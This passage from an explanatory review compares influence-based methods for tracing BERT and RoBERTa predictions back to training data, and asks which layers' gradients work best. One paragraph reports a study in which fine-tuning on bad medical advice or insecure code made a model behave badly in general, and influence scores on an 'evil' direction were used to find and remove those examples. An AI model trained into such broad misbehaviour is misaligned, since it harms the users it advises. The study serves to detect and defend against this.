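| AGNews, tiny BERT | −.018 / .033 | −.021 / .028 | −.166 / .130 | −.174 / .131 | −.090 / .072 |
| MNLI, BERT-base | – | .006 / .026 | – | −.198 / .169 | −.004 / .005 |
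| Toxicity, RoBERTa-base | −.011 / .023 | .001 / .003 | −.030 / .033 | −.038 / .030 | −.001 / .006 |

The word-overlap column shows the results of replacing the similarity of final vectors with TF-IDF, a standard measure that gives rare shared words more weight. TF-IDF beats both last-layer methods on the two simpler tasks but fails on MNLI, where a single "not" can reverse the label.

Yeh and colleagues claim a 4- to 10-fold improvement over earlier methods, which is about right for the three BERT tests. For RoBERTa, the improvement over the best last-layer method is only 1.4- to 3.5-fold, and the standard deviations are around .02, so most of the difference could be noise.

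For BERT-base, removing the 60 MNLI training pairs that the embedding method ranked highest affected a test prediction more than removing 5,000 pairs chosen by last-layer TracIn.

They also tried to correct 40 misclassified comments by removing the 50 most harmful training examples and retraining. This fixed a mistake 73% of the time when they chose the examples with TracIn-WE, and 33% of the time with the last-layer influence function. Retraining with nothing removed fixed 30%, so the last-layer scores barely helped. In a second test, they kept the 200 most harmful comments but blanked out the most harmful word in each. This fixed 70% of the mistakes, which is good evidence that splitting influence by word picks out something the model learned from.

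All these tests compare the first layer with the last. Yeh and colleagues didn't score BERT's middle layers, or all of its layers together, and the tiny BERT has few if any middle layers. The computing time needed for retraining is probably one reason. The MNLI test alone required 19,800 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base at about 320 minutes each on Google's TPU chips, or roughly 12 years of chip time.

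#### Sentences with no words in common

Two sentences with no words in common still share BERT's start and end markers, [CLS] and [SEP], so their TracIn-WE score can be nonzero. In another constructed example, the markers alone gave a product of 1.15 for two sentences with similar meanings and −0.05 for two unrelated ones.

To test this, Yeh and colleagues considered only the 5,000 training comments with the least overlap with each test comment. Removing helpful comments changed the score by −.018 and removing harmful ones changed it by .026, compared with −.006 and .010 for last-layer TracIn. Without the markers and other common tokens, the effect disappeared (.003 and .001).

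But they got these results only by freezing the embeddings during training. With trainable embeddings, as in the main tests, removing examples chosen by any of the methods did not move the predictions in the expected direction. Their explanation is that two synonyms start with similar embeddings and can drift apart if training changes only one of them. In ordinary fine-tuning, sentences with no words in common may also have too little influence on each other to detect by removing up to 100 examples.

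### The challenge from the middle layers

Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested layers throughout the network in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*. They took eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, with up to 4,500 training examples each, and flipped 20% of the training labels at random. After fine-tuning, they scored every training example by its influence on a validation set, separately for the embeddings, four equal groups of attention layers, and the classification head (the last layer). They then removed the 30% of examples with the worst scores, retrained, and measured accuracy on new test examples. They ran every setting with ten random seeds on RoBERTa-Large, a 24-layer relative of BERT, and three generative models (Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B).

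A layer group's cancellation was a poor guide to accuracy after filtering, since the correlation between the two across runs was never stronger than 0.4 in either direction. The embeddings did have the least cancellation, as Yeh and colleagues would predict, in the three models for which Vitel and Chhabra report it (RoBERTa-Large, Llama and Mistral).

Vitel and Chhabra also prove that adding parameters with high cancellation can improve a score. Suppose that a mislabelled example and a clean one have gradients of 2 and −1 for one parameter, and 5 and −5 for another, where they cancel completely. For a validation example with a gradient of 1 on both parameters, the gap between the two examples' scores is 3 with the first parameter alone and 13 with both. Gradients cancel when examples have opposing gradients, and this opposition also helps tell the examples apart. The theorem guarantees only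 that some validation example benefits. If the validation gradient for the second parameter were −0.2, adding that parameter would shrink the gap from 3 to 1. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge such cases.

For TracIn, these are the proportions of comparisons that each layer group won against the others:

| Layers used for TracIn | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
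| Word embeddings | .54 | .44 | .40 | .50 |
| First quarter | .50 | .54 | .42 | .61 |
| Second quarter | .40 | .54 | .57 | .48 |
| Third quarter | .44 | .38 | .48 | .29 |
| Last quarter | .36 | .22 | .30 | .20 |
| Classification head | .17 | .17 | .22 | .20 |

The title of their paper doesn't fit this table. With TracIn, the method Yeh and colleagues studied, the first layer beats the last in all four models. What the table does show is that in the three generative models, some group in the first half of the network does better still. (The Llama results count for little, since no method there clearly beat removing 30% of the examples at random.)

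#### RoBERTa-Large

For the model closest to BERT, the best layer depended on the scoring method. TracIn did best with the embeddings. Cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, did best in the third quarter of the network. DataInf, which approximates the influence function with little compute, did best in the last quarter. It was the strongest of the three, winning 70% of its comparisons with all other combinations of method and layer. So the general advice to use early or middle attention layers doesn't apply to the BERT family.

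The last quarter of the attention layers is also quite different from the classification head, which did poorly with all three methods. "Last" can refer to either, and distinguishing them resolves much of the apparent conflict between the two papers.

#### Ranks and votes instead of averages

How scores are combined matters about as much as the choice of layer. Vitel and Chhabra normally average an example's scores over all validation examples, which lets a few large values dominate. For instance, training example A with scores of −2, −2 and 9 would average 1.7, while B with scores of 1, 1 and 1 would average 1. Averaging would remove B first, even though A's negative scores mark it as harmful for two of the three validation examples.

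The experiments included two alternatives, both of which ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong. The first ranks the training examples separately for each validation example, then adds the ranks. The second, for each validation example, gives $k$ votes to the most harmful training example, $k - 1$ to the next, and so on down to zero.

Voting helped the classification head most. In Mistral, on a task about whether a sentence answers a question, filtering by the head's average TracIn score gave 71.0% accuracy, worse than the 76.9% from random removal. Using the same scores with voting gave 83.8%, close to the 87.1% from removing all the mislabelled examples. In RoBERTa-Large, voting moved the head's TracIn scores from tenth to second in the ranking of methods, although averaging remained better on CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

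The head's gradients therefore contained useful information that averaging hid. Averaging doesn't explain why the last layer failed in Yeh and colleagues' tests, because they ranked training examples separately for each test example.

### Fixing one prediction and cleaning a dataset

Yeh and colleagues look for the few training examples behind one prediction, often 100 or fewer out of 50,000, while Vitel and Chhabra look for examples that are bad for the task as a whole and remove nearly a third of the data. Flipping an example's label reverses the direction in which it pushes the model, and this reversal may show up in many layers. Finding the comments behind BERT's mistake about the word "lazy" requires a much finer comparison, for which shared words may be especially useful.

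Vitel and Chhabra also trained their models differently, keeping the word embeddings frozen and training only the classification head and small matrices added to the attention layers, a technique called LoRA. They still computed gradients for the embeddings, but no training example could have influenced the model through parameters that never changed. Their embedding scores can therefore only measure how similar two examples are to the model. This disadvantage, which the embeddings didn't have in Yeh and colleagues' main tests, makes their first place for TracIn in RoBERTa-Large more impressive.

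A layer whose gradients are good at detecting wrong labels isn't necessarily the layer that stored what the model learned from them, which limits what either study can tell us about where BERT learns. Settling the practical question for BERT would require fine-tuning all of BERT-base, scoring the examples separately in each of its 12 layers, and running both tests on the same scores. Finding where BERT stores what it learned would require an intervention, such as resetting one layer to its values before fine-tuning and checking which predictions revert.

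### From training data to parts of the model

Instead of asking which examples affected an answer, we can ask which ones affected something inside the model. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, do this with one change to the influence function. They choose a direction $v$ in the vectors at layer $\ell$ that stands for some concept, and replace the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of the model's activity along that direction:

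$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla_\theta \big(v^{\top} a_\ell(x_{\text{test}})\big)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

Here $a_\ell(x_{\text{test}})$ is the model's vector at layer $\ell$. The direction can come from a simple classifier trained on the vectors, like the one Hao and Linzen used to find singular and plural subjects in BERT.

The aim is to avoid selecting examples that merely resemble the wording of the test input. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets in which half the examples contained bad medical advice, insecure code or similar faults. Training on such examples can make a model behave badly in general. They ranked the examples by their influence on a direction for "evil", removed the top ones and retrained. Concept Influence reduced the bad behaviour more than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets, though the abstract reports only comparable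 performance. It took about as long to compute (1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161). A shortcut that measures each training example's activity along $v$, without computing gradients, took 57 seconds and often did about as well as influence functions.

*LAYERIF* (Askari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses influence to judge layers instead of examples. It computes influence functions separately for each layer, with that layer's own Hessian, and adds up the positive scores, which mark training examples that raise the validation loss. It treats a high total as a sign that the layer is poorly trained. The totals for one model differ from task to task. Allocating add-on modules to layers based on these totals improved accuracy by 1.61% over the best alternative, and using the totals to set how many parameters to delete from each layer improved it by 0.90%. These gains are small,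 and they test the totals only indirectly. A layer's total also depends on the size of its gradients, so it isn't clear that the total measures how well the layer is trained.

Both papers tested generative models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Among the experiments on layers, only those with BERT, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-Large used BERT-like models.

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) comes closest to combining tracing through layers with tracing back to training data. It traces interpretable units inside large language models to the training examples that shaped them. Earlier studies had found that certain patterns in the data correlate with the appearance of induction heads, attention heads that continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token before. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* also changes the training data and checks whether these heads form differently.

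The same could be done for subject-verb agreement in BERT, using the singular and plural directions that Hao and Linzen found. If the direction is taken from the subject's vector at layer 6, only the embeddings and the first six layers could carry any influence, because later layers don't affect that vector. Ranking Wikipedia sentences by their influence on the direction would suggest which ones may have taught BERT to mark the subject's number. Testing this would require repeating the pretraining without the highest-ranked sentences, probably in a much smaller BERT, and checking whether the direction still forms.
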